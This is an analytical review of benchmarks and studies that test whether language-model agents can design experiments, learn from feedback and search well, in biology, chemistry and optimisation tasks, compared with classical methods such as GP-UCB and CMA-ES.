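SciGym uses published models of living systems, such as the signals inside a cell, in which many substances change at once, whereas a BoxingGym law fits on one line. Duan and colleagues took 350 of these models from BioModels, a public repository. Each model lists its substances and the reactions that connect them, and a simulator can use it to plot every concentration over time. Duan and colleagues delete all the reactions and ask the agent to recover them.

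Take an enzyme E that turns a substance S into a product P. First E and S join into a complex ES, which can fall apart again. Then ES releases P and the unchanged enzyme:

E + S ⇌ ES → E + P

The agent receives the coded names of four substances but not the reactions that connect them. In each experiment it changes a starting concentration, and the environment returns new curves for all four substances. If the agent sets E to zero and no P appears, the enzyme must be necessary. If P appears only after ES has built up, ES is probably an intermediate. The agent can also write Python code to analyse the curves, or simulate its own proposed reactions and compare the results. It has 20 rounds to experiment, write code or do both, and must then submit a complete model.

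Duan and colleagues score the submission on which substances the agent has correctly linked, how many whole reactions match the original, and how closely the submitted model's curves follow the true ones. None of these scores directly checks the equation for the speed of each reaction.

The evaluation covered six models from early 2025 or before, tested on the 137 smallest systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. It recovered 32% of the missing reactions, and 38% of the reactions it proposed were right. These figures fell to 17% and 21% when a match also had to include modifiers, substances that change the speed of a reaction without being used up. A modifier's own concentration may stay constant, so the agent has to vary it and watch for changes in other substances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 44% of the links between reactants and products but only 4% of those between reactants and modifiers.

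Performance fell quickly as the systems grew. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the error in the curves rose from about 0.1 with two reactions to 0.55 with ten. Larger systems have many more possible connections. There are 12 ways for one substance to turn into another in a system of four, and 90 in a system of ten, not counting reactions that combine substances. The limit stayed at 20 rounds, so the decline reflects having fewer rounds relative to the system's size as well as harder reasoning. Testing large systems with more rounds would help separate the two effects.

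All six models did better with experiments than when they had to propose reactions straight away. Without experiments, they also had no coding tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the experiments alone. Duan and colleagues then changed the starting concentrations slightly and reran the submitted reaction models. The errors grew with the size of the change, which suggests that the agents had partly fitted the curves they had seen instead of finding the reactions behind them.

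SciGym makes the task easier in one respect by returning complete curves with no noise. *Time-Series as Feedback*, a 2026 conference paper, tests agents on noisy curves. The agents choose experiments as they go to identify which of several reaction mechanisms is occurring. Agents that saw only the raw curves beat a method that didn't adapt its experiments. They did better still when the environment also calculated how well each mechanism fitted the data. Part of the difficulty is therefore interpreting the curves, even when the agent has a short list of possible mechanisms.

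Newer models still do poorly on large simulated problems. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), agents look for drug targets in a synthetic biobank, a simulated store of medical data. Nine agents each worked on 20 worlds under each of three budgets, for a total of 540 runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 40 points out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 35. Just over half of the runs scored no higher than zero, and only six scored more than 80.

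### Earlier worlds made of text

Before BoxingGym and SciGym, researchers tested agents in text-based worlds that the agents explored by typing commands. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) turned primary-school science into 30 tasks, such as boiling water or testing whether a fork conducts electricity. Some tasks came in pairs. In one pair, an agent might already know that a metal fork conducts, but to find out whether "unknown substance B" does, it has to build a circuit and see whether the bulb lights up.

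The best agent, a 1.5-million-parameter model that learned by acting in the simulated world, averaged 0.17 out of 1. Two 11-billion-parameter models trained on science questions and recorded demonstrations averaged 0.08. All of these agents had trouble with basics such as finding the right room, so their scores depended on much more than scientific ability.

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) moved from known school experiments to discoveries. Its 120 tasks cover eight themes, including the cause of an illness in a space colony and the dating of ancient objects. Agents are scored on whether they finish the task, take the relevant steps and can state what they discovered. In one task, an agent must tune a reactor by working out that a crystal's frequency equals 96 times its density reading plus 102. An agent that found the right setting by trial and error would lose the marks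 for explaining the relationship. Agents that had done well in earlier text worlds failed most of the tasks. Later environments, such as PhysGym and DiscoverPhysics, apply the experimental loop to physics.

### BBQ-Bench: guessing a hidden function

Wu, Zhang and Zhang removed the scientific setting. In BBQ-Bench, the hidden system is one of 20 functions, half on numbers and half on strings of letters. One function, for example, returns 1 for prime numbers and 0 for others. In each round the agent submits inputs, sees the outputs and updates a note of up to 300 words. It then predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs, and solves the task if every prediction is right. Otherwise it continues, for up to 20 rounds with strings and 30 with numbers.

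Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the tasks over four trials. It found 6x³ − 9x² + 2x + 3 with only four queries, the minimum needed to determine a cubic's four coefficients. Any four points with different x-values fit some cubic or simpler curve, so those queries couldn't confirm the guess, and the model relied on the function being simple. GPT-5.1 came second, and several recent models beat the human testers, who were 12 first-year students at MIT.

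From the run records, Wu and colleagues concluded that models probably failed mainly because they settled on a false hypothesis too early. For example, one function moves the alphabetically lowest letter of a string forward one place, the second lowest two places and so on, so "abc" becomes "bdf". GPT-4.1 counted letters from the left instead, and it kept submitting strings already in alphabetical order, for which both rules give the same output. The string "cab" would have exposed the mistake, because the true output is "fbd" and counting from the left gives "dce". GPT-4.1 first tried an unsorted string on its nineteenth query, and it didn't notice that the result contradicted its rule.

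More data sometimes seemed to hurt performance. On this task, GPT-4.1 found the rule in 13 of 200 attempts when it saw only the sample inputs and outputs. In ten longer trials without notes carried over between rounds, it was right in one of 219 rounds, and that was before it had made any queries. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extra data itself distracted the model. The 219 rounds are weaker evidence than 219 independent attempts would be, because every round in a trial builds on the same earlier queries. The result also covers only one model and one function.

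The scoring also gave the models hints, because they saw the test inputs after every round. GPT-5.1 switched from a rule about repeated letters to the correct rule, which was to look for "ab", after seeing that many of the test inputs contained "ab". The students had to write down the rule in words and probably had no such hints, which makes the comparison with them less fair. Wu and colleagues suggest that a future version could require models to state the function in code or words.

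## Shuffled results: a test of whether agents learn from feedback

An agent in a feedback loop receives results but doesn't have to use them. For example, to find genes that affect some trait of a cell, such as how much of an immune protein it makes, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off one gene at a time. They call the gene a hit if the effect passes a set threshold. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes and often only a few per cent of them are hits, so it makes sense to test the likely ones first. A language model could list good candidates from domain knowledge, test them round by round, and find many hits without using any of the results.

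Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) built BioDiscoveryAgent for this task. In each round, a program sends a language model a description of the experiment and the results so far. The model returns a reflection, a research plan and a list of genes to test next. The oracle is recorded data from earlier laboratory screens. In five rounds, usually of 128 genes each, the agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found on average 21% more hits than the best Bayesian optimisation method on each dataset. Its lead was especially large in the early rounds, when domain knowledge helps most.

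Roohani and colleagues also tested whether seeing results helped the agent, using 30 rounds of 32 genes on one dataset. One version of the agent saw the goal and the results, another saw only the goal, and a third saw only the results without knowing what the experiment was for. The version with both did best. The goal-only version did better than the results-only version at first but fell behind later.

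This suggests that the agent learned, but removing the results also changes the prompt in other ways. A long record of experiments adds text to the prompt, which might help the model recall more biology even if it ignores which genes were hits.

### How the control works

The shuffled-feedback control keeps the text and breaks the link between genes and outcomes. The agent tests genes as usual, but the evaluator randomly reassigns the outcomes among them before showing them to the agent. Suppose the agent has tested six genes from three families, A, B and C, whose members do similar jobs in the cell:

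| Gene | True result | Shuffled result |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | hit | miss |
| A2 | hit | miss |
| B1 | miss | hit |
| B2 | miss | miss |
| C1 | miss | hit |
| C2 | miss | miss |

Both versions contain the same genes and two hits. An agent that learns would test more of family A after seeing the true results, but would probably test B and C next after seeing the shuffled ones. The evaluator counts true hits in both cases, so an agent that ignores its results should score about the same either way.

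When hits are rare, shuffling leaves most labels unchanged. If a round of 100 genes has five hits, about 90 of the 95 misses will still be labeled "miss", but each hit has only a 5% chance of keeping its label. The control therefore mainly tests whether an agent follows up its hits. An agent that learned only which genes to avoid would perform almost as well with shuffled results.

A run with no results is also useful because it separates the benefit of true results from the harm of shuffled ones. False hits in shuffled results can mislead the agent, so the gap between the true and shuffled runs combines both effects.

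### No loss from shuffled results

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, applied the control to BioDiscoveryAgent without its optional tools, such as literature search. They used five gene datasets and five rounds of 128 genes, and shuffled both the measured values and the hit labels. These are the mean numbers of hits across the five datasets, with five runs on each:

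| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Every model did slightly better on average with shuffled results. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models chose genes from prior knowledge and didn't adapt to feedback.

Random choice found 30.3 hits under the same budget. Qwen2 did no better than random choice even with true results, so its scores only show that it couldn't do the task. Claude's scores are much better evidence about learning from feedback, because it found far more hits than random choice and found no fewer when the results were false. But with five runs per dataset, the test could have missed a small benefit from true results, and five rounds give an agent only four chances to act on earlier results. In Roohani and colleagues'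 30-round test, the same Claude model did benefit from results on one of the same datasets.

Gupta and colleagues also ran two classical methods, a Gaussian process and Linear UCB, which applies the GP-UCB rule to a linear model. Both used numerical descriptions of the genes from the same language model that the agent used. The better of the two beat the agent on all five datasets with Qwen2 and on four of the five with Llama. However, picking the better method afterwards favors the classical methods. The Gaussian process found 148 hits on one dataset but fewer than random selection did on the other four.

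In the paper's own hybrid method, LLMNN, the language model names five promising genes, and a program fills the rest of the batch with the most similar untested genes. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the version without written reasoning found an average of 90.7 hits, compared with 84.2 for Linear UCB and 58.6 for BioDiscoveryAgent with a gene-similarity tool. When random genes replaced the model's five choices, the average fell to 48.1, so the model's knowledge contributed to the result.

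They also tested LLMNN on three molecular tasks, such as finding the molecules that dissolve best in water. Linear UCB found more hits than the same Claude version on two of the three. They excluded BioDiscoveryAgent because it can propose molecules outside the library. The evidence that language models ignore feedback therefore comes only from the gene datasets, although the paper's abstract states the conclusion more generally.

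### A larger test with a newer model

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* They used recorded data from Cell Painting, a method in which dyes stain different parts of a cell and software measures thousands of features in the microscope images. In each of ten rounds, the agent picks 100 tests from about 8,000 gene knockouts (cells with one gene switched off). A gene is a hit if knocking it out changes the target feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus, with a p-value below 0.05. They repeated the search ten times for each of ten target features, for 100 runs per condition and 800 in total.

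These are the mean numbers of hits for two versions of Claude Sonnet:

| What the agent receives | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | not run | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results, extra measurements and a hypothesis register | not run | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits and GP-UCB found 19.5. The hypothesis register is a list of possible mechanisms that the model rewrites each round, giving each a confidence level and marking it active, weakened or abandoned. The agent with the register also sees which other image features changed in some of the tested cells, so the register alone may not explain its extra 2.1 hits.

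The shuffled run used the simpler agent without a register. That agent scored 29.3 hits with true results and 18.4 with shuffled ones, a difference of about 11. The abstract gives a larger difference of 13.0 because it compares the shuffled run with the register agent. Compared with having no results, the simpler agent scored about nine more hits with true results and about two fewer with shuffled ones. That loss of two hits could be due to chance overall (p = 0.15), although it was clear on two of the ten features.

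Agents found more hits with true results than with shuffled results on all ten features, by between 3.5 and 30.6 hits. If shuffling made no difference, either version would be equally likely to produce more hits on each feature, and the chance of the same version doing so on all ten would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. Wainrib and colleagues report p = 0.003 after correcting for the number of comparisons.

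One run on nucleus brightness shows how the agent used its results. In the first round, the agent found TAF1 and POLR2A, two genes involved in copying DNA into RNA. Over the next three rounds, it tested 38 more genes from those two families and found three more hits, a rate of about 8%, compared with 1.9% for the whole library. In the sixth round, it found two hits linked to the cell's system for breaking down proteins, and a batch built around that system then produced six more. The agent finished with 35 hits, compared with 28 in an example run in which it saw no results.

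### What changed between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6

True results added 8.9 hits for Sonnet 4.6 but only 1.7 for Sonnet 4.5, a gain that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that Sonnet 4.5 often proposed genes that weren't in the library. With results in the prompt, 45% of its proposals were invalid, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. For Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth. The invalid proposals were real genes, usually from sensible families, but the recorded data had no outcomes for them. The program replaced them with random genes, so Sonnet 4.5 could have drawn the right conclusion from a hit and still ended up testing random ones.

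Random choice finds 11 hits per 1,000 tests, so by a rough calculation, random replacements would account for about five of Sonnet 4.5's 21.8 hits. That leaves about 17 hits among the 547 genes it chose itself, or 3.1 per 100. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 gives about 28 hits among 909 genes, the same rate.

The estimate somewhat favours Sonnet 4.5, which had used up fewer of the good candidates and so had more left to find. Even so, much of the newer model's advantage may have come from keeping to the list of available genes. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that the upgrade changed several abilities at once. Automatically rejecting invalid genes and prompting Sonnet 4.5 for replacements would help separate the effects of those changes.

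### Is there a capability threshold?

Wainrib and colleagues conclude that useful learning from feedback appears only once a model is capable enough. Two models from one company can't establish a threshold, because gradual improvement with capability would produce the same two scores. The team also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 on Gupta and colleagues' datasets, so the disagreement between the two studies could come from the model, the data, the prompt or the number of rounds.

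The prompt gave the agent considerable help. In each round, a program listed the five most common prefixes among the names of all the hits. Related genes often share a prefix, as TAF1 and TAF5 do, so the program did part of the pattern-finding. The instructions also told the model to prioritise genes with similar names. The shuffled run shows that the whole agent depended on true results, but it can't show how much of the pattern-finding the language model did. A useful comparison would be a simple program that tests more genes with the most successful prefixes.

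The comparison with GP-UCB is also weak. Wainrib and colleagues based its measure of gene similarity on a database of protein interactions. They call this choice deliberately conservative and expect richer measures to narrow the gap. The way genes are described can matter a lot. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on one dataset, Linear UCB found 35 hits with descriptions from Llama and 93 with those from Qwen2.

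Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, tested more models on 20 other CRISPR screens, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. They removed the hit labels instead of shuffling them, so the model still saw which genes it had tested. The scores show how many times more hits each model found than random choice would:

| Model | Without hit labels | With hit labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
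| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.55 | 3.86 | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.32 | 2.65 | 14% |

All five models did better with the labels. Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest scores but the largest proportional gain, which makes a threshold within this range unlikely. But all five are 2026 models, so there could still be a threshold below their level.

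The gains are far smaller than the 44% that true results added for Sonnet 4.6. Edwards and colleagues' prompt had no list of prefixes, and it told the model to use only its knowledge of biology, which may have discouraged the model from using the results. The prompt also described the cells, the treatment and the definition of a hit in detail, so the model could choose well from the start.

The language models probably didn't use all the information in the results. Edwards and colleagues trained a small specialised model on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes from the results so far. When it took over from Gemini after three rounds, the score rose from 4.71 to 5.67. Some of that gain may come from what the small model had learned about genes from the earlier screens. Edwards and colleagues also ran the two rival agents on the same screens. The agent with the hypothesis register scored 2.76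 and LLMNN scored 2.39, but these screens supply only hit labels, not the image measurements the register agent was designed to use.

### Testing single decisions and later feedback

Experimenters can also apply a shuffle to one decision at a time. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) gave the model DeepSeek V4 Pro a budget of 20 trials to find good settings for adapting a neural network that predicts solutions of physics equations. Its first proposal, made before it had seen any score, typically beat about 92% of randomly chosen settings, so domain knowledge or good habits gave it a strong start here too.

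Chan and Mora Jimenez then returned to recorded points in 18 runs, shuffled the earlier scores among the settings already tried, and asked the model for its next proposal again. The proposals shifted in every run, typically by about as much as changing one of the 12 settings. Rewriting a score such as 0.0129 as 1.29e-2 had no comparable effect, so the model was responding to which settings had received which scores. This doesn't show that its response was sensible, since a model can also overreact to new data.

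Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, separated the effect of the scores from that of the order of the entries. Suppose a record lists strategy A with a score of 0.9, followed by strategy B with 0.1. An agent that follows the scores should switch to B if the two scores are swapped, but not if the complete entry for A moves below the one for B. An agent that always picks the first entry would do the reverse. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, swapping scores changed decisions and moving complete entries didn't. In a longer experiment-planning task, false scores in the old records led to worse final results even though the agent kept receiving new, correct measurements.

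Shuffling is harder to interpret when only part of a system receives the shuffled results. *FGSS-BO* (2026) introduces a method of the same name that combines language-model-based Bayesian optimisation with a component that manages hypotheses. In each of six pairs of runs, that component received true results in one run and shuffled results in the other, while the model that predicts results received true ones in both. The shuffled version made faster early progress and the true version had a better average final result, but both differences were within the range of chance. Because the rest of the system still received true results, the test can only show what feedback adds to that component.

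An agent can also use its first results well and gain little from later ones. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested this on 36 recorded protein datasets. Claude Opus 5 adjusted both a smaller program that predicts how well protein variants work and the rule for choosing which variants to measure next. The program started with 96 measurements and received 96 more in each of six rounds. In one version, Opus 5 revised its choices every round. In the other, it made one recommendation in the first round, and the program kept to it while retraining on each new batch.

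Repeated feedback changed the average quality of the program's rankings by −0.011 on a transformed correlation scale (95% interval −0.028 to 0.007). Zeng and Luo therefore detected no benefit from the later rounds of feedback, but they couldn't establish that the two versions were equivalent. Both versions had the first 96 measurements, so the comparison doesn't show how much Opus 5 learned from those.

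## Numerical search: language models against classical optimisers

Shuffling an agent's results tests whether it uses feedback at all. An agent can pass that test and still search badly, for instance by making small changes to a mediocre recipe and never trying better ones. An evaluator can measure search separately by hiding what the experiments are about. If the agent sees only parameters called x1 and x2 and gets one number back per experiment, its knowledge of chemistry or biology helps little. The evaluator can then compare it with a classical search program given the same number of experiments.

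### LEAPBench and the trajectory score

LEAPBench, short for Learning Efficiency in Adaptive Processes, has 55 tasks that can be run this way. According to Pareto's *Introducing LEAPBench*, 45 come from biology, such as choosing the conditions for a fermentation, and ten come from randomised trials in education. For each task, Pareto fitted a regression model to published results and used it as the oracle. In each of up to 30 rounds, the agent proposes a design and the oracle returns one number. The biology data consist of more than 2,700 measurements from over 370 studies. That averages only about 60 measurements per task, so the oracle has to estimate the results of most possible designs.

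An endpoint score counts the best result of a run and ignores when the agent found it. LEAPBench adds a trajectory score, the area under the best-so-far curve. If yₜ is the outcome of round t, the best result so far is

bₜ = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₜ)

and dividing the area by the number of rounds n gives an average:

trajectory score = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

Suppose two agents both start at 0.5 and rise to 0.9, one at round 7 and the other at round 15 of 30. Both have an endpoint score of 0.9, but the faster agent averages 0.82 over the 30 rounds (six at 0.5 and 24 at 0.9), while the slower one averages about 0.71 (14 at 0.5 and 16 at 0.9). If each round is one laboratory experiment, the faster agent reaches 0.9 eight experiments sooner.

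The trajectory score also rewards a good first guess. An agent that starts at 0.8 and never improves gets a score of 0.8, well above the slower agent's, although it has learned nothing from its experiments. The score therefore measures how soon an agent gets good results, whether from search or prior knowledge.

Averaging over tasks requires a common scale, because an easy task gives every method a high score. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) sets random choice at 0 and the best statistical method at 1:

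normalised score = (agent − random) / (best statistical method − random)

If random choice averaged 0.60 and the best statistical method 0.80, the two agents in the example would score 1.10 and 0.57. A score of 1 is hard to reach because the best method is identified from the results and can differ between datasets.

Pareto first tested eight models. On 53% of the biology tasks, different models had the best endpoint score and the best trajectory score. On many of these tasks the two winners finished within 1% of each other, but the trajectory winner got there in a median of 7 rounds, compared with 15 for the endpoint winner. The *LEAPBench* leaderboard (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) now covers twelve models, and the endpoint and trajectory winners differ on 25 of the 55 tasks.

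The 53% probably overstates how much the two scores disagree. When two models finish within 1% of each other, chance can decide which one wins on the endpoint, and another run might reverse the order. Repeating the runs and counting how often the winner changes under the same score would give a baseline for the 53%.

### The comparison with GP-UCB

Pareto removed the parameter names to compare the language models with GP-UCB on equal terms. The share of tasks on which a model had a higher trajectory score than GP-UCB ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model beat GP-UCB on significantly more than half of the tasks.

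If all 55 tasks count, Gemini's 64% against GP-UCB is 35 wins. Two equally good methods would split the tasks at least that unevenly about 6% of the time, and with eight models the chance of at least one such split is higher. Gemini could therefore be as good as GP-UCB or somewhat better. Llama clearly lost to GP-UCB, winning 11% of the tasks, or six.

### When domain wording does harm

Pareto also ran the tasks with the parameters' real names. The names helped on the education tasks, where the literature generally favours the choices that work, but they hurt more often than they helped on the biology tasks.

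The harm was greatest on six biology tasks in which the most common choice in the literature is not the best one. Models that saw the names kept proposing the common choice, even when a rarer one had given better results. Without the names, models found the best option more often.

These six tasks show that names can mislead a model, but they can't show how often this happens in practice, because they are cases where the usual choice is wrong. The oracle also determines which choice counts as best. Pareto fitted it to published data, which may include few measurements of the rarer options, so some of the differences between its results and common practice could be errors in the fitted model.

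### Training a model to search

Pareto then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the comparison, on more than 5,000 runs from 29 biology tasks. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward, here the trajectory score. The trained model improved on 14 of 21 tasks it had not trained on, some of them from education. This is weak evidence that training helped, because 14 or more improvements would occur about 9% of the time even if training had no effect. Llama also started so low that it could improve a great deal and still score below GP-UCB.

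Other work supports the idea that models can be trained to search. *When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?*, a 2025 conference paper, found that language models trained on examples could mimic statistical search strategies and sometimes beat models that reason at length, while using a fraction of the compute. The small gene-screen model that Edwards and colleagues trained also gained much more from hit labels than the general language models did.

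### Greedy search on unknown functions

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) studied how language models move through a search space. They gave three models 50 trials to find the lowest point of an unidentified function. They compared the models with CMA-ES, a classical optimiser that draws trial points from a normal distribution. After each batch, CMA-ES shifts the distribution towards the better points and adjusts its width and orientation.

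The table gives the average number of wins for the three models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Coverage is the share of the search space that each method probed.

| Tasks | Model wins | CMA-ES wins | Model coverage | CMA-ES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions, 2 settings | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 physical systems, 2 settings | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard test functions, 2 settings | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
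| 48 standard test functions, 5 settings | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

Redko and colleagues call the models greedy because they stay close to the best point found so far. The invented functions have many low points, so descending from almost any starting point gives a good result. In the physical systems, the best point is isolated, and a method that only searches nearby is likely to miss it. The models also moved in fairly straight lines, while the path of CMA-ES was about as winding as a random walk.

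DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on the invented functions don't fit this explanation. It had the best record there, with 89 wins to 11, but it probed 71% of the space, far more than CMA-ES did, so its success can't have come from staying in one place. The same model searched differently on the physical systems, where it probed only 14% of the space and lost 60 of 100.

Redko and colleagues also gave each model ten random points on a bowl-shaped function and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, even when the prompt told the model to act as a Bayesian optimiser. However, staying near the best result is reasonable on a bowl, because it has only one low point. The low coverage on the physical systems is better evidence of greedy search, because it coincided with losing.

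The models typically found their best point around trial 40 to 46, and CMA-ES around trial 32 to 35. The models were often still improving when the budget ran out, so they may only have needed more trials. Redko and colleagues repeated the five-setting tasks with 75 and 100 trials, and the overall pattern was the same.

They trace the weakness to how language models take in results. CMA-ES updates its cloud after every batch, and Bayesian optimisation refits its statistical model. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during a run, and new results reach it only as text in the prompt. But fixed weights can't be the whole explanation. GP-UCB also applies a fixed rule to the list of past results, and a language model could in principle apply an equally good rule to the list in its prompt. Some models have learned to mimic statistical strategies, which suggests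 that this is possible in practice.

A hybrid called Centaur lets the language model override some of CMA-ES's proposals, and CMA-ES then learns from the results. Centaur beat the plain language models on 67 of the 100 physical systems and 38 of the 48 five-setting functions. CMA-ES alone beat them on 60 and 35, respectively, so most of the hybrid's advantage may come from CMA-ES.

Redko and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models to speed up kernels, small programs that run one calculation on a graphics chip. Over five rounds of feedback, the share of working kernels generally rose in CUDA, a common language for such programs, and fell in TVM IR, a rarer one. In TVM IR, the models did about as well as a classical tuning program on inputs of normal size, but the tuner beat them on 65–71% of kernels when inputs were unusually small. The models also received different starting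 material in each language, so their unfamiliarity with TVM IR may not explain the whole difference.

### Recognising the function

These tests did not use the strongest available models. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with GP-EI, a form of Bayesian optimisation that picks the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. The comparison used five classic test functions, each in its original form and in a disguised form, with 120 evaluations per run. Opus 5 beat GP-EI on most of these ten tasks.

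The disguise reorders the settings, reverses some of them, stretches each scale and changes the units of the result. These changes move the best point but keep the problem's basic structure. GP-EI did about equally well on both forms. Opus 5 did worse on the disguised versions of the three functions with five or six settings. On the originals, its error dropped suddenly when it recognised the function from its values and recalled where the best point was. On two of the functions, Ackley and Rastrigin, the best point is the centre of the search space, and Opus 5 hit it exactly.

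Even in disguise, the model recognised some of the simpler functions, so a famous function is a poor test of search.

The result also depended on whether Opus 5 could see its own earlier reasoning. In one version it worked in a single long conversation. In the other it got a fresh prompt each time, with every past point and value but none of its earlier thoughts. The figures are the average gap between the best value found and the true optimum, for undisguised functions with one evaluation at a time:

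| Function | GP-EI | Opus 5, fresh prompts | Opus 5, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2 settings) | 0.0004 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 |
| Hartmann-3 (3 settings) | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-6 (6 settings) | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.000002 |
| Ackley (5 settings) | 3.4 | 8.8 | 0 |

With fresh prompts, Opus 5 lost to GP-EI on three of these four functions. There were only five runs per cell, and the averages for fresh prompts vary so much that one or two bad runs could explain them. Still, Redko and colleagues also gave their models only the past points and values at each step, so a model that had noted that a function looked like Ackley could not read that note later. Part of the weakness they found may therefore come from the prompt.

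A language model cannot recognise randomly generated functions from its training text. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) draws such functions from a Gaussian process and compares an agent with and without access to a statistical model. The statistical model helped most clearly on functions with 12 and 16 dimensions. These functions satisfy the usual assumptions of Bayesian optimisation, so the test probably overstates the statistical model's benefit, but the results also suggest that the agent alone struggles to search unfamiliar functions with many dimensions.

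### Chemical reactions with named ingredients

The strongest evidence in favour of language models comes from tasks in which they see the names of what they are choosing. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models and six versions of Bayesian optimisation on six sets of recorded reactions. In one set, the agent picks a base, a ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst), a starting material and an additive, and receives the measured yield from a table. Each search ran for 20 rounds and was repeated 20 times.

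The leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single goal. Their advantage was clearest on two of the harder ones, the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction and a modification of the molecule staurosporine. The easiest dataset is a poor test of any method, because random choice typically found a reaction with close to 100% conversion.

Bayesian optimisation has difficulty choosing from lists of ingredients. The simplest way to turn three ligands into numbers is to write them as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is then equally far apart, so a good yield with one ligand doesn't raise the prediction for a chemically similar one. MacKnight and colleagues also tried describing each molecule by numerical properties, which improved results on one dataset and worsened them on two, including Buchwald–Hartwig. A language model takes the names as input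 and may already have learned which ligands behave alike.

The models may also have seen the answers in training, since the Buchwald–Hartwig data came out in 2018. MacKnight and colleagues offer the amide coupling dataset as evidence against this, because the models did well on it even though it was too recent to be in most training data. Pure recall is therefore unlikely for that dataset, but amide coupling is one of the best-studied reactions in medicinal chemistry, and general advice about it is easy to find.

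The sixth dataset had two goals, a high yield of the wanted product and a low yield of an unwanted one, and Bayesian optimisation did better on it than the language models. Most sets of conditions had several measurements that didn't agree. When MacKnight and colleagues judged each set by its worst measurement, the language models fell behind, but when they used the best measurement, the models often came out ahead. The models may have given too much weight to single high results. Several improved when the prompt included the data's source paper, but that paper is about optimising this reaction, so it may have revealed part of the answer.

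The models also differed from Redko and colleagues' greedy searchers in how widely they explored. MacKnight and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy. If p is the share of experiments that used a given option, and there are n options, then

H = −(sum of p × log p) / log n

With four solvents and 20 experiments, normalised entropy is 1 if each solvent is used five times, 0.5 if two solvents are used ten times each, and 0 if the same solvent is used throughout. The language models had higher entropy than Bayesian optimisation on most datasets. High entropy alone doesn't show good search, since random choice would score close to 1, but the models also achieved good yields.

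Some models repeated experiments despite an instruction not to. Because results came from recorded tables, most repeats used up one of the allowed experiments without providing new information. The models that repeated themselves often settled on poor conditions. A few lines of code that reject repeats would fix this. Bayesian optimisation never repeats an experiment, because it only considers untested candidates.

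### What differs between the tasks

In the unlabelled version of LEAPBench, a language model and GP-UCB begin with the same information. In the reaction tasks, the language model begins with knowledge from a large part of the chemistry literature, while Bayesian optimisation begins with a list of unrelated codes. The two results are compatible because a model with ordinary search ability can still win by starting in a good region and knowing which options are similar. The named version of LEAPBench shows that the literature can also lead a model to the wrong region.

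The type of setting also matters. Optimising a continuous setting such as temperature takes small, precise adjustments, which a fitted curve is good at, while choosing among 24 additives requires knowing what the additives do. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings and for unfamiliar chemistry, but their datasets had no continuous settings, so the first recommendation rests on general reasoning.

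Even within chemistry, the way a task presents molecules can change the result. *When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?* reports that reasoning models failed at optimising molecules written as SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. They failed partly because they read SMILES poorly and partly because the prompts were long, with many candidates to choose from. They did much better with chemistry software and a statistical filter. The pattern reversed on protein segments of four amino acids, where models without tools did well and agents with tools relied on them too heavily.

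Some of the success with proteins was luck. In one of the two protein tasks, models with no information about the protein often started with four alanines, a plain and cautious guess that happened to score very well. The same guess helped less in the other task.

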